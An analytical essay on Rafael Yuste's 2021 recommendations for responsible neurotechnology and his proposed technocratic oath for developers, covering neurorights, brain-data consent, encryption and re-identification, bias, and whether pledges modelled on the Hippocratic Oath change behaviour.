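# Rafael Yuste's recommendations for responsible neurotechnology and the technocratic oath

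## Rafael Yuste, the 2017 workshop and the two proposals

Neurotechnology refers to devices and methods, implanted or worn, that record or alter nervous system activity. Rafael Yuste, a neuroscientist at Columbia University in New York, has helped to build the field and has campaigned for rules to govern it. Two of the proposals he has backed address the people who make the devices. One is a set of ten recommendations that he and 22 co-authors published in the journal *Neuroethics* in 2021. The other is the technocratic oath, a voluntary pledge for engineers, scientists and entrepreneurs modelled on the physicians' Hippocratic Oath. A workshop that Yuste organised at Columbia in May 2017 helped lead to both.

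Yuste studied medicine in Madrid before moving to the United States for research, according to *Rafael Yuste* (2023), an interview from CNIC, Spain's national cardiovascular research centre. He has taught at Columbia since 1996. In 2011, he and a small team of scientists proposed what became the BRAIN Initiative, a US federal programme that has funded hundreds of laboratories to study how neurons and their circuits give rise to thought (Hond, *The Need to Protect the Data in Our Brains*, 2022). Yuste told Hond that one aim was to start a new and economically promising field. He now warns about neurotechnology, which he had asked the government to fund, but he remains enthusiastic about its medical uses. He also chairs the Neurorights Foundation, an advocacy organisation that he co-founded with the human rights lawyer Jared Genser and the investor Jamie Daves (Neurorights Foundation, *Meet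 our people*).

### Reading and writing

A brain-computer interface (BCI) links brain activity to a computer. One neuroscientist paralysed by amyotrophic lateral sclerosis used a BCI to run his laboratory, write grant applications and send e-mails. Other users steer a cursor, a wheelchair or a robotic arm.

Deep brain stimulation (DBS) sends signals into the brain through surgically implanted electrodes, which deliver current to the tissue around them. Doctors have long used it to ease the symptoms of movement disorders such as Parkinson's disease, and more recently to treat depression. It helps tens of thousands of patients a year, but it is imprecise. According to the Columbia Data Science Institute's *In New Study, DSI Researchers Controlled Behavior in a Mouse's Brain*, the current acts on a large volume of neurons, and nobody knows exactly which ones.

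People in the field often call recording "reading" and stimulation "writing". The ten recommendations appear in *Recommendations for Responsible Development and Application of Neurotechnologies*, where Goering, Klein and colleagues (2021) acknowledge that "writing" is a metaphor. They use it for electrical activity that a device delivers precisely enough to produce a particular result. They define brain data as any data recorded from the activity of brain tissue.

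Brain decoding has improved since the 2017 workshop, when researchers could tell from a brain scan that someone was thinking of a person and not a car, but little more. Scientific American's *Advances in Mind-Decoding Technologies Raise Hopes (and Worries)* opens with a scene from May 2020, in which Jerry Tang, a doctoral student at the University of Texas at Austin, looked at a whole sentence that a computer had decoded from brain activity. The sentence was jumbled and ungrammatical, but recognisably about someone in their twenties without a driving licence.

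The example of writing that matters most for Yuste comes from his own laboratory.

### The mouse experiment

In *Controlling Visually Guided Behavior by Holographic Recalling of Cortical Ensembles*, Carrillo-Reid, Han and colleagues (2019) trained thirsty mice to respond to bars drifting across a screen, while holding the mice's heads still under a microscope. A mouse could lick a spout for water when the bars had one orientation (the "Go" signal), but had to hold back when they were at right angles to it. The mice did this well by about the tenth day of training.

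The team, with Yuste as senior author, had injected viruses that made neurons in the visual cortex light up when active and made many of them fire under a second laser, so the researchers could both watch single cells and switch them on. They found that the Go bars reliably activated the same group of about 14 neurons, which they call an ensemble. They then used a statistical model to identify the cells most representative of the group. Switching on a couple of these "pattern completion" neurons could activate the rest.

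The researchers first tried this while the mice looked at faint bars. They scored each mouse by its rate of correct licks minus its rate of wrong ones. The mice scored 58% with the faint bars alone and 83% when the researchers also stimulated pattern completion neurons. Stimulating cells unrelated to the task made the mice worse at it.

They then removed the bars and stimulated two neurons while the mice saw only a grey screen. In about 5% of these trials the full Go ensemble became active, and the mice then mostly licked, scoring 71%, compared with 18% when only part of the ensemble became active. The delay before the lick did not differ statistically from the delay after real bars.

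Yuste has described the experiment in stronger terms. He told Asher-Schapiro (2021), in *Out of my mind*, that his team could make the animal see things "as if it were a puppet". In an interview for Coda Story's *Who owns the rights to your brain*, he called the behaviour of the mice identical to that of mice seeing the real image. Goering and colleagues repeat the word "identical" and speak of "a hallucination of sorts". "Identical" is a fair description of the licking in the trials in which the ensemble came on, but it leaves out the other 95% of trials, and licking is not enough to establish what the mouse experienced. Carrillo-Reid and colleagues propose as a hypothesis that ensembles are "perceptual states".

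Yuste also still moves quickly from mice to people. La Voz de Galicia (2025) quotes him as saying "today in mice, tomorrow in human beings". But the method needed gene-carrying viruses, a thinned skull and an animal that could not move its head. Luis Carrillo-Reid, the lead author, said at the time that treatments for patients were still far away, and Genser, Yuste's ally, told Coda Story that implanting images in a human brain was far away too. Karen Rommelfanger, then director of the neuroethics programme at Emory University, told Asher-Schapiro that warnings of for-profit mind control were overblown for such a young line of research. The experiment is good evidence that a handful of cells can trigger a learned behaviour, but it offers very little evidence about when anyone could do this to a person, or whether a consumer device ever could.

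Despite its limits, the result changed how Yuste spent his time. He told Coda Story that he was ecstatic in the laboratory and already making plans. At home that evening, he realised that humans would be able to do the same to other humans. He did not sleep, talked to his wife, who works in human rights, and decided to get involved in "cleaning up the mess". His model was the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Columbia physicists did part of that work in a building he can see from his office window, and some of the project's physicists later argued for controls on atomic energy. He has since called the discovery his "Oppenheimer moment", according to the Fundación para el Periodismo's *Rafael Yuste advierte sobre la manipulación cerebral*.

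Yuste says the mouse experiment led to the workshop, although *Cell* received the paper in August 2018, more than a year after the workshop, and published it in June 2019. Laboratory results usually come well before the paper, however, and his group had been close to this one for some time. In 2016 it had created artificial ensembles in the mouse cortex. The Kavli Foundation's *Researchers "Reprogram" Network of Brain Cells with Thin Beam of Light* describes how the team suspected that it had implanted an unfamiliar image and was planning a behavioural test to find out. Yuste was also worried about the ethics before the mouse paper appeared, and in 2016 he and the philosopher Sara Goering published on the gaps in existing ethics guidelines.

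### The workshop and the 2017 comment

The US National Science Foundation funded the three-day workshop. Hond counts twenty-five experts, including scientists, engineers, ethicists and lawyers. They came from universities and research institutes in the United States, Canada, Europe, Israel, China, Japan and Australia, from international brain projects, and from two companies with a stake in the outcome, Google and the Los Angeles start-up Kernel. The organisers had picked four areas of concern in advance, and the participants refined and endorsed them. The participants called themselves the Morningside Group, after the Columbia campus where they met. They later became the Neurotechnology Ethics Taskforce, though much of the press and the Neurorights Foundation's website still use the older name.

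In November 2017 the group published a short comment in *Nature*, *Four ethical priorities for neurotechnologies and AI* (Yuste, Goering, Agüera y Arcas et al., 2017). It opens with an invented case in which a paralysed man controls a robotic arm through a BCI. One day, when he is annoyed with the research team, the robotic hand crushes a cup and hurts an assistant. He apologises for a malfunction, but wonders whether his annoyance had something to do with it.

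That story belongs to the first area, identity and agency, where agency means a person's ability to choose their own actions. The paper also cites a real case, in which a man who had used a brain stimulator for depression for seven years could no longer tell whether his reactions came from the device, the illness or himself. "It blurs to the point where I'm not sure...frankly, who I am," he said.

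On privacy, the group feared that brain data would give advertisers and insurers far more powerful tools, and wanted devices to share nothing without the user's explicit consent. Enhancement, which the 2017 comment calls augmentation, could make people feel pressured to adopt devices that extend their memory or senses, and could lead to an arms race between militaries. An earlier study had found that Google's advertising system showed women lower-paying job postings than it showed men, and the group saw no reason why brain devices would be free of similar bias.

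Yuste and colleagues judged existing codes, including the Declaration of Helsinki on medical research with human subjects, insufficient for neurotechnology. They called for an international convention and asked governments to set up bodies for open debate and to turn the group's guidelines into policy.

The comment ends by discussing the people who build the devices. The authors warn that companies, judging by their past record, will often put profit ahead of their duties to society. They add that most technologists mean well but face ethical dilemmas for which nobody has prepared them. They propose embedding a code of conduct in industry and academia, starting with ethics training for engineers, developers and research trainees when they join a company or laboratory. The precedent is medicine, where students learn about confidentiality, avoiding harm, beneficence and justice, and then take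 the Hippocratic Oath.

The comment does not propose an oath for engineers, but it clearly contains the beginnings of the idea. Training can help an engineer who has never faced a particular dilemma. It is less clear how training helps an engineer who knows the right answer but whose employer would lose money by it, and profit was the authors' first worry.

### From four concerns to five rights

The term "neurorights" appears in the 2017 comment only in connection with identity and agency. Yuste's group has since extended it to all four areas and split identity and agency in two. Columbia University's *Data for Good* gives the resulting five:

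- Personal identity: technology must not disrupt a person's sense of self.
- Free will: people make their own decisions, without manipulation by neurotechnology.
- Mental privacy: brain data stay private, under strict rules for their sale and use.
- Equal access to mental augmentation: global guidelines keep the distribution of enhancing devices fair.
- Protection from algorithmic bias: developers counter bias in their algorithms, with input from user groups.

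The wording varies slightly between accounts. In Hond's version, for instance, the right concerning bias protects people from discrimination based on their brain data rather than from biased algorithms.

### How the two proposals came about

The oath came before the ten recommendations. *Data for Good* describes it as newly drafted by members of Columbia's Neurotechnology Center, and Medical Xpress' copy of the same text, *Researchers create guidelines to ensure ethical development of neurotechnology* (2020), is dated 25 March 2020. The journal *Neuroethics* received the paper with the recommendations eleven weeks later, on 11 June 2020. While the paper was under review, Yuste was already seeking a stronger measure. Asher-Schapiro (2020) reported in December that he had called for neurorights to be added to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. *Neuroethics* accepted the paper on 15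 April 2021 and put it online two weeks later. The oath appeared in print in 2022 in *A Technocratic Oath*, a book chapter by Álamos, Kausel and colleagues that bases the pledge on seven ethical principles.

Goering and colleagues never mention the oath, even though Yuste was one of the paper's two corresponding authors and the draft existed before they submitted the paper. Yuste is the only one of the paper's 23 authors who is also among the chapter's seven, but journalists tend to merge the two projects. Rodrigues (2024), interviewing Yuste for the Brazilian news agency Agência Brasil, attributed the oath to the Morningside Group, and Yuste went straight on to explain that the idea was to copy medicine. The published record ties the oath to Yuste and six co-authors, but it does not show that the workshop's participants endorsed it.

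The two proposals also involve different kinds of rule. Self-regulation means rules that a profession or industry adopts for itself, with no legal penalty for breaking them. Binding law means enforceable constitutions, statutes, treaties and court orders. The oath is self-regulation, and Álamos and colleagues describe its Hippocratic model as legally non-binding. The 2021 recommendations are harder to classify. Some would have researchers and companies change their own habits, while others, such as restrictions on the commercial sale of brain data, would need legislation. The paper itself is not binding. Even the Universal Declaration is non-binding, as Yuste and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 when they called for a convention as well.

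## What the ten recommendations of 2021 ask for

The ten recommendations come at the end of the *Neuroethics* paper, after long discussions of identity and agency, privacy, bias and enhancement. Other bodies had already issued guidelines on neurotechnology, including a working group of the US National Institutes of Health in 2018 and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, in 2019. Goering and colleagues welcomed these guidelines but found them not specific enough.

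They do not sort their own ten by legal force, but one can infer it from what each would involve.

| Recommendation | Who must act | Law or goodwill |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Establish neurorights | Governments, and everyone who handles brain data | Law |
| 2. Improve informed consent | Researchers, companies, research funders | Rules already bind federally funded US research; mostly goodwill elsewhere |
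| 3. Collect brain data only from people who opt in | Anyone who collects brain data | Companies can adopt it freely; only law makes it general |
| 4. Encrypt brain data along its whole path | Device makers, companies, laboratories | Companies can adopt it freely; only law makes it general |
| 5. Restrict sharing and sale | Legislators and regulators | Law |
| 6. Recognise bias | Researchers, companies, journals, regulators | Mostly goodwill |
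| 7. Counteract bias | Researchers, companies | Goodwill |
| 8. Encourage commercial responsibility | Companies, with scientists and ethicists | Goodwill |
| 9. Promote equitable access | Manufacturers, insurers | Goodwill |
| 10. Create an international commission | Nobody named | International cooperation, for guidance only |

### Why regulate neurotechnology in particular

The paper concedes early on that the threats neurotechnology poses to identity, agency and privacy are "not unique or exceptional". One ethicist it cites fears that future devices could implant one person's memories in another person, who could not tell them from their own. But psychologists have already planted false childhood memories using only words and pictures, which the paper treats as just as disturbing.

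They would still regulate neurotechnology, because they expect it to alter the brain more precisely than conversation does, possibly without the person noticing. It is also easier to oversee. No government can supervise what friends and relatives say to each other, but using a brain device is a distinct event that a person can accept or refuse after weighing the risks. On privacy, they argue that people can partly control their words and facial expressions, but a brain recording bypasses that control. They also thought it might be too late to restrict the collection of location and shopping data, whereas devices for recording everyone's brain all the time did not yet exist.

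The point about oversight shows that rules for devices are feasible, but not that brain data deserve more protection than other data that reveal the same things. Goering and colleagues themselves cite research that predicted people's sexual orientation, religion and politics from their Facebook "likes". Nita Farahany, a legal scholar at Duke University, told Spichak (2025), in *The Controversial Push for New Brain and Neurorights*, that any biometric data used to infer a person's mental state deserve more protection, whether or not they come from the brain.

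### The case against relying on consent

Most rules on personal data depend on individual consent. Once a person clicks "I agree", a company can generally do whatever the agreement allows. Goering and colleagues give several reasons why this works badly for brain data.

People rarely read the agreements. In a 2012 study by Victoria Plaut and Robert Bartlett, over 80% of participants said they did not read the licence agreement at all or were "not really reading anything". Another 16.5%, apparently of the whole sample, said they skimmed it.

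Even careful readers cannot know what they are agreeing to, because nobody can predict what brain data will reveal in future. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (Bagley, Rose and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers decoded more than fifty classes of mental process from brain scan maps that other scientists had archived for unrelated purposes. A company could likewise store recordings today and wait for better decoders.

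Consent also fails to protect people who refuse to share their data. Suppose a games company uses EEG headsets, which record the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, to learn how customers of a certain income react to offers inside a game. It can then guess how similar people will react, even if they have never worn a headset. Netflix similarly predicts a viewer's tastes from those of others. The authors admit that it is less obvious how to draw such inferences from neural data than from social media data.

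Some people cannot easily refuse. Employers already monitor workers' communications and health habits, and someone who declined brain monitoring could reasonably fear losing their job. Teenagers might agree so that their friends do not leave them out.

These problems need different remedies. Plainer agreements could help people who do not read the current ones, and employment law could protect workers who refuse. Neither would help the person who never wore a headset. Protecting that person means limiting what companies do with data that other people gave willingly.

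### What users may and may not agree to

Recommendation 2 aims to improve consent. Users should learn in plain language, with pictures where possible, what a device will record or "write", who will do it, for how long and why, and how they can withdraw. Researchers and companies should revisit consent over time. The recommendation also calls for funding to study long-term risks, since little is known about them.

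Recommendation 3 would make the collection of brain data opt-in by default, so a company could not treat a user's failure to object as consent. The company would need specific consent for each use, its purpose and its duration.

Recommendation 1 contains two "strict" rights, under which nobody may compel a person to give up brain data or to have data or code written into their brain. It also includes a right to restrict commercial transfer and use. It would prohibit some commercial reading and writing "regardless of consent status", depending on what information the data contain or what someone could infer from them.

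The opt-in rule and the prohibition can coexist if the prohibition bans some uses outright and consent governs the rest. But the recommendations do not specify which uses are banned. A ban on all commercial reading would outlaw every consumer headset, so the ban's scope depends on the condition about information, and the recommendations neither list the kinds of information that would trigger the ban nor name anyone to decide. The scope would also widen as decoders improve, because people could infer more from the same recording, and a sale that was lawful one year might be unlawful the next.

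Their objections to consent still apply inside the boundary. An opt-in rule stops companies from treating silence as agreement, but it does not make anyone read the terms. More detailed choices mean more to read, and the paper acknowledges this added burden.

A smaller conflict is that Recommendation 3 allows exceptions to the opt-in rule for imminent threats to public safety, provided the authorities follow established legal procedures. This is hard to reconcile with a strict right not to be compelled to give up brain data.

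*Mental privacy* (Szoszkiewicz and Yuste, 2025) describes a problem that a single opt-in would not solve. A user of a meditation headset, for example, consents in the morning, and the device goes on logging small changes in anxiety or attention later in the day. Often the user has no practical way to inspect or delete the record. Szoszkiewicz and Yuste want people to have continuing control, built into the device and its software.

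They also call a ban on all sharing or trade of neural data "hard-line" and offer two alternatives. One is "data solidarity", which would treat neural data as a shared resource for the public good and give contributors a share of the benefits. The other would classify all neurotechnology, including consumer products, as medical devices. Data solidarity puts much more weight on the benefits of sharing data than the 2021 paper did, but this is not clearly a reversal for Yuste, since that paper asked for "substantial restrictions" and never for a total ban.

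Bagley and colleagues describe another proposal, which relies less on the user's judgement. Companies that hold neural data would owe their users duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality, much as doctors and lawyers do. They could not resell the data, whatever the user had signed. This would settle the conflict between consent and prohibition more clearly than the 2021 text does, though enforcing it would require legislation or court rulings.

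### The comparison with organ sales

Recommendation 5 calls for substantial restrictions on the commercial sharing or sale of brain data. Goering and colleagues think brain data may need protection similar to that given to human tissue and organs. The United States and other countries tightly regulate the commercial use of tissue and strictly prohibit the sale of organs, even by willing sellers. These laws protect bodily integrity and prevent exploitation by removing the financial incentive.

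The analogy does show that the law already does not recognise consent in some cases. It also fits the worry about exploitation, because poorer people would be under the most pressure to sell.

Brain data differ from a kidney in other ways. A person who sells a kidney no longer has it, but a company can copy a recording any number of times. The harm from a recording comes mostly from what others later infer, and it can fall on people who took no part in the sale. A headset user typically gets nothing for the data, and the company profits by passing them on, so a ban on paying the user would miss most of the trade. The analogy also supports a complete ban on sales, which goes further than the 2021 recommendations.

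Their other comparison, with medical records, is closer. US health privacy law (HIPAA) limits how hospitals and insurers share patient information, but it covers only certain organisations, and the paper acknowledges that it has gaps. Yuste told Spichak that brain data should be protected as strictly as medical data.

Some scientists fear that restrictions would also hinder research. *Towards an understanding of global brain data governance* reports that most of the neuroscientists questioned had not heard of neurorights, and it notes concern that such rights might prevent the collection of brain data. The text of recommendation 5 partly addresses this concern because it targets commercial sharing, but its heading refers to restricting the "sharing of brain data" in general.

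### How easily can someone identify a person from brain data?

One reason for the restrictions, also given in the heading of recommendation 5, is that people could re-identify the source of supposedly anonymous data. Some laboratory results support this. *Bridging Privacy and Utility (2025)* cites a model that matched EEG recordings to the right person among 109 people with over 95% accuracy. In another test with 12 people, matching still worked on recordings made almost a year apart.

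These tests measure whether a recording can be matched to one person in a known group. Finding a stranger's name is harder. Pernet, Arvaneh and colleagues (2026), in *An expert consensus on identification likelihood in NeuroImaging data*, had experts rate 34 types of data from 1 to 5. Raw EEG scored 3 for singling out (distinguishing one person from others) but only 2 for re-identification, mainly because few public databases link brain recordings to names. The paper also cites a study of MRI scans with the faces removed, in which the rate of correct matches fell from 9.6% with 157 candidates to 0.03% with 865,000.

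Pernet and colleagues conclude that, apart from faces, sharing such data is in theory no riskier than the behavioural profiling that advertisers already use. This weakens the case for restricting research data, but it applies less to consumer devices, because the experts assumed that researchers had removed names and other identifying details. A headset company usually has its customers' names and e-mail addresses, so unlike an outsider, it can already link the data to individuals. Also, only four experts took part in the discussion that settled the EEG ratings.

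Technical defences still give only partial protection. *Riemannian Suppression of Cross-Session Identity Leakage in Motor-Imagery EEG (2026)* presents a method for hiding a person's identity in one mathematical summary of the EEG signal, but attackers who use other features of the signal can still identify people to a substantial degree.

### Encryption and the other technical safeguards

Recommendation 4, the most technical of the ten, calls for brain data to be encrypted all the way from the recording site to the output device, and suggests homomorphic encryption as one method. Ordinary encryption protects data in storage or in transit, but a server normally has to decrypt them before it can analyse them. With homomorphic encryption, the server adds and multiplies the encrypted numbers directly and returns an encrypted answer that only the holder of the key can read. A headset could send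 encrypted EEG to a company's server and get back a concentration score that the company never sees.

The method has been slow. In May 2026, Sun, Mao and colleagues judged it still far from ready for devices that must respond to the brain in real time (*Revisiting Privacy Preservation in Brain-Computer Interfaces*). In November, some of the same researchers reported much faster results in *TopoCryptoEEG* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Their system verifies a user's identity from encrypted EEG. The computation took about 1.4 to 2 seconds on a desktop processor and 14 milliseconds on a graphics card. Two earlier schemes, adapted to the same task, took about 27 seconds and over 1,400 seconds.

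That is fast enough for a service that updates a concentration score every few seconds. The timings are weaker evidence that the system could control a robotic arm, because they leave out recording and transmission. The system also needed about 14 gibibytes of memory on the processor, and the team tested it on datasets of only 14 and 9 people.

The same work shows why encryption should cover the whole path. In an older design, the user's device first converts the EEG into a list of 32 numbers and encrypts only that list. The server compares it with the stored list of the person the user claims to be, and returns a score. If *q* is the user's list, *t* the stored list and *c* a fixed threshold, then for a single recording the score is

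|*q* − *t*|² − *c* = |*q*|² − 2*q*·*t* + |*t*|² − *c*.

A dishonest user who can read *q* on their own device can subtract |*q*|² from the result of each attempt. Subtracting one attempt's result from another's then removes |*t*|² − *c*, which never changes. This leaves a linear equation in the 32 unknown numbers of *t*. Thirty-three attempts give 32 equations, enough to work out the victim's list if the attempts are sufficiently varied. Zeng and colleagues simulated 131 such attacks, and 33 attempts sufficed in every one, with an average error below 0.2%. Their system blocks this attack by extracting the 32 numbers on the server, under encryption.

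A more basic limit is that encryption keeps out thieves but does not restrain whoever holds the key. A company that holds it can decrypt the data and sell them. Results can also leak information. Sun and colleagues warn that someone who queries a system repeatedly may infer a user's state from its answers, even when the inputs stay secret.

The other safeguards in recommendation 4 vary in how ready they are:

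- **Processing near the recording site.** If the headset analyses the signal itself, the raw recording need not leave it. Farahany wants companies to keep such data on the device. *NeuroPriv (2026)*, a privacy filter for wearable EEG, has so far had a laboratory evaluation on data from 36 people. Its developers have yet to measure its speed and energy use on real wearables.
- **Sending only the minimum data.** The authors call this "succinctness". It is simple to state but hard to carry out, because the signal that reveals concentration may also carry traces of identity, fatigue or illness.
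- **Access logs.** Each time an employee or researcher opens the data, the system should record it. The authors suggest a blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter secretly, "or equivalent". Bagley and colleagues report that blockchain systems for BCIs are still research prototypes.
- **Verifiable hardware.** A device can prove cryptographically that it is genuine and runs the manufacturer's software. The methods exist, but commercial headsets often lack them.
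- **Limits on storage.** The authors ask for "sensible guidelines" on how long to keep data. Bagley and colleagues would set the period by what decoders may be able to do by the end of it, which argues for early deletion.

Most of recommendation 4 is therefore technically possible in 2026, at least for simple consumer products. The main obstacle is that companies have little reason to pay for safeguards that also limit their access to the data.

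### Bias, companies, access and a commission

Recommendations 6 and 7 concern bias in both research and algorithms. Goering and colleagues give the example of cochlear implants, which engineers developed on the assumption that deafness is a defect, though many Deaf people reject that view. They also note that trials of medical devices have mostly enrolled white participants. Under recommendation 6, researchers and companies would state the assumptions and limitations of their work, and journals could require authors to do so. Recommendation 7 is to consult future users, recruit more diverse participants and teams, and use bias checklists or training.

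Nearly all of this is voluntary, but the paper's most concrete success story came from action by a public authority with legal powers. In 2019, New York insurance regulators acted against UnitedHealth Group over an algorithm that steered Black patients away from better care.

Recommendation 8 calls for scientists and ethicists to work with companies, and proposes recognition for those that behave responsibly. It uses IBM's ethics framework for AI as a model. A grant in the name of IBM and Columbia's Data Science Institute supported the paper. Companies that decline face no penalty. This is a mild remedy for the problem the paper describes earlier, that US rules protecting research participants do not bind privately funded companies, and that non-invasive consumer devices can reach the market without approval from the Food and Drug Administration.

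In recommendation 9, the authors ask manufacturers and insurers to make effective enhancement devices affordable, for instance through subsidised prices. They cite evidence that people who buy brain stimulators for home use have much higher incomes than the general US population. They do not say who would pay for the subsidies, and they call the recommendation a "reminder".

Recommendation 10 proposes a permanent international commission, modelled on the summits on human gene editing. It would meet regularly, give ethical guidance and include patients, carers and the public. The paper acknowledges that such meetings often attract a narrow, privileged group already invested in the technology. It does not specify who would convene or fund the commission, or what would happen if countries ignored it.

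### An example: selling data from an EEG headband

Suppose a company sells an EEG headband that helps people concentrate, and an advertiser offers to buy the data. The company would have met few obstacles so far. According to the European Brain Council's *European Charter for the Responsible Development of Neurotechnologies*, medical EEG systems need approval before sale in the European Union, while consumer ones need only the CE mark, which shows that a product conforms to EU rules.

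Under recommendation 2, the company would have to explain the proposed sale plainly, including how long the advertiser could use the data and how a customer could withdraw. Under recommendation 3, it would have to ask customers to opt in to the sale separately, because their consent to concentration training does not cover advertising. It could not sell the data of customers who ignored the request.

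Recommendation 4 would leave the company with less to sell, because the headband would process the signal itself and transmit only what the training requires, perhaps a single score. Recommendation 5 would restrict the sale of data even from customers who had opted in, and recommendation 1 would forbid it if the data revealed, or could reveal, sufficiently sensitive information.

The bias recommendations would have the company disclose whose brains it used to develop the score and test whether the score works equally well for other groups. Under recommendation 8, an ethicist might advise against the deal, and the company could earn some public credit for refusing. Recommendation 9 is a reason to accept the deal, since selling data is an obvious way to fund a cheaper headband, but poorer customers would then be giving up privacy to get one.

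The text is unclear about whether the company may sell the concentration score. Goering and colleagues define brain data as data that are *recorded*, but the company calculates the score from a recording. If the definition excludes such scores, the company could keep the EEG private and still sell a list of customers who lose focus in the afternoon.

It is also unclear whether the recommendations cover a company that keeps the data and shows the advertiser's messages to distracted customers itself. Recommendation 5 covers sharing and sale, so it would not obviously apply. Recommendation 1 also covers commercial "use", but only for the unspecified kinds of sensitive information. If the company sold the data anyway, the customer would need a law or a contract to stop it.

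## The technocratic oath and the analogy with medicine

The technocratic oath is a voluntary pledge that relies on the consciences of the people who design a company's products. It first appeared in 2022 in a short chapter of *Protecting the Mind*, a book on neurotechnology and the law. Álamos wrote the chapter with Kausel, Baselga-Garriga, Ramos, Aboitiz, Yuste and Xabi Uribe-Etxebarria, who founded and runs the AI company Sherpa.ai. IBM and Columbia's Data Science Institute partly funded the work, as they had the recommendations.

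The oath's wording is not freely available. The publisher sells the chapter, and a Chilean university repository restricts access to its copy. The free summary names seven principles but does not include the words a developer would recite. This is a practical problem for a pledge meant for a whole industry, and one the Hippocratic Oath does not have, since anyone can look it up.

### Who would swear it

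Yuste asked for such an oath before the Columbia draft of 2020. In *Las nuevas neurotecnologías y su impacto en la ciencia, medicina y sociedad* (2019), a lecture at the University of Zaragoza, he called for developers of both neurotechnology and AI to adopt a code during their training, as medical students do. In 2024 he told Rodrigues that everyone who develops or administers neurotechnology should take the oath.

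In *Rafael Yuste, neurobiólogo profesor en la Universidad de Columbia, sobre neuroderechos*, an interview by Iriarte Rivas and Olivares Muñoz (2021), Yuste also said that a company like Facebook would need a kind of technocratic oath if it entered the field. A company's pledge covers all its staff at once, but new management can drop it, whereas an engineer can carry a personal oath from job to job.

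The proposers have also differed on whether the oath should be mandatory. Uribe-Etxebarria, interviewed in Telos' *Xabi Uribe-Etxebarria* while he and Yuste were still working on the text, said that taking the oath should be a requirement for working in AI. The chapter's oath, however, is voluntary. Neurotechnology has no body with the power to turn people away, which a requirement would need.

### The seven principles

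The four standard principles of biomedical ethics are beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice. According to *Proactive Ethical Design for Neuroengineering, Assistive and Rehabilitation Technologies*, they are the most widespread approach among health professionals and in their ethics courses. Álamos and colleagues add dignity, privacy and transparency.

The definitions of beneficence, justice and dignity below are Yuste's, from the 2021 interview. The others are the usual meanings of the terms, and the examples are not the oath's wording.

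| Principle | Meaning | What it could mean for a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficence | Act for the good of others | Check that a feature actually helps the wearer |
| Non-maleficence | Avoid causing harm | Look for long-term changes in mood before selling a brain stimulator |
| Autonomy | Let people make their own informed decisions | Let the user switch off or overrule a device that adjusts their brain activity |
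| Justice | Treat everyone the same way | Make sure an EEG headset also works on people with thick or curly hair |
| Dignity | Treat people as human beings, not objects | Refuse to build a stimulator whose purpose is to keep workers at their desks longer |
| Privacy | Protect personal information | Record and keep only the brain data that the device needs |
| Transparency | Be open about what a device does | Tell users what the device infers about them and who receives the result |

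In 2021 Yuste based the oath on only three principles, which he took from the Belmont Report and described as a modern codification of the Hippocratic Oath. The Belmont Report, however, is a 1979 US government document on research with human subjects. Its principles became influential largely because federal regulations and review boards put them into effect, so it is a poor example of what a pledge can achieve without enforcement.

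The seven principles can conflict. An implant that streams recordings to a clinic around the clock might serve beneficence by warning a patient of a seizure, but the streaming would reduce the patient's privacy. Doctors face similar conflicts, but they can consult detailed guidelines and a long record of past cases. In a related criticism, *Ethics and Governance of Neurotechnology in Africa* calls the OECD's principles for neurotechnology laudable but insufficient, and argues that the field also needs legal and technical mechanisms to put such values into practice.

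### The argument from medicine

The case for the oath rests on an analogy:

1. People who build neurotechnology have power over others comparable to that of physicians.
2. The Hippocratic Oath has led physicians to use their power responsibly.
3. A similar oath would therefore lead neurotechnology developers to use theirs responsibly.

Álamos and colleagues state the conclusion more cautiously, writing that the oath "could help" to establish a core of ethical principles.

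Yuste argues that medicine, like neurotechnology, manipulates the human body and can help or harm. The comparison is convincing for implants, where an engineer's mistake can injure a patient as badly as a surgeon's. The designers of a consumer headset that only records have less power over any one person, though they may affect a million people at once.

Physicians and engineers differ more in their relationships with the people they affect than in their power over them. A physician has a duty to a particular patient, even when a hospital pays the salary, while an engineer has a contract with an employer and may never meet a user. *Ethics and Neuroscience* suggests that the Declaration of Geneva, the World Medical Association's modern version of the Hippocratic Oath, could cover neurotechnology with little change. That would suit a clinic, but the declaration's leading promise concerns the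 health of "my patient", and someone who buys a headset for gaming is not a patient.

Yuste told Rodrigues that all doctors have to take the Hippocratic Oath, and he said in Zaragoza that no doctor anywhere graduates without this code "in their DNA". But *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* (2021) says that many laypeople wrongly believe doctors still take it. The disagreement is partly about what counts as the Hippocratic Oath. *A Hippocratic Oath for mathematicians?* (2021) reports that a third of US medical schools use a version that the physician Louis Lasagna wrote in 1964, while the Declaration of Geneva is more widely used. Many new doctors therefore swear some form of oath, but the wording varies and few recite the ancient text.

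Yuste said in the same lecture that a patient in any era, under a dictatorship or a democracy, always finds a doctor who will help. The historical record does not support this claim. Physicians in Nazi Germany carried out lethal experiments on prisoners, and the World Medical Association adopted the Declaration of Geneva in 1948 partly in response. *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* notes that medicine has refined its codes especially after disasters of this kind.

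Lobotomy is a closer parallel to neurotechnology. In the mid-twentieth century, doctors cut connections in the brains of tens of thousands of psychiatric patients, leaving many of them passive and emotionally flat. The neurologist who introduced the operation won a Nobel Prize in 1949. Many of these doctors thought they were helping, so a promise to help would not have stopped them, though better evidence about the results might have.

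Doctors today also have other reasons to behave well, since a doctor who harms patients can lose their licence, face a disciplinary board or be sued. Most doctors work under both an oath and these penalties, so their good conduct cannot show how much the oath contributes. The chapter's claim that the oath's "professional weight" has led to responsible practice may be partly true, but the history of medicine alone cannot establish it.

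### Do oaths change behaviour?

Experiments can test the effect of an oath separately from that of penalties. In *Truth Telling Under Oath*, a laboratory study published in 2019 by the economist Nicolas Jacquemet and colleagues, people could gain money by lying. Some of them first signed a solemn oath to tell the truth. The oath cut lying by half when the experimenters reminded participants that "a lie is a lie", but had a weaker effect when the experiment used neutral language. People under oath also took longer to decide whether to lie.

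This is evidence that a promise without penalties can change what people do. But the participants made their choices soon after signing, with small sums at stake, and they knew exactly what would break their promise. An engineer might face a dilemma ten years after taking the oath, with a career at risk, and have to decide whether a vague word like "dignity" applies.

The Dutch bankers' oath is closer to working life. Since 2015, bank employees in the Netherlands have had to take an oath or make an equivalent affirmation, and a disciplinary body can fine or ban those who break the rules that come with it. If Dutch bankers have behaved better since then, the penalties may be as much the reason as the oath itself. The technocratic oath has no penalties, so even a clear success in Dutch banking would be weak evidence that it would work.

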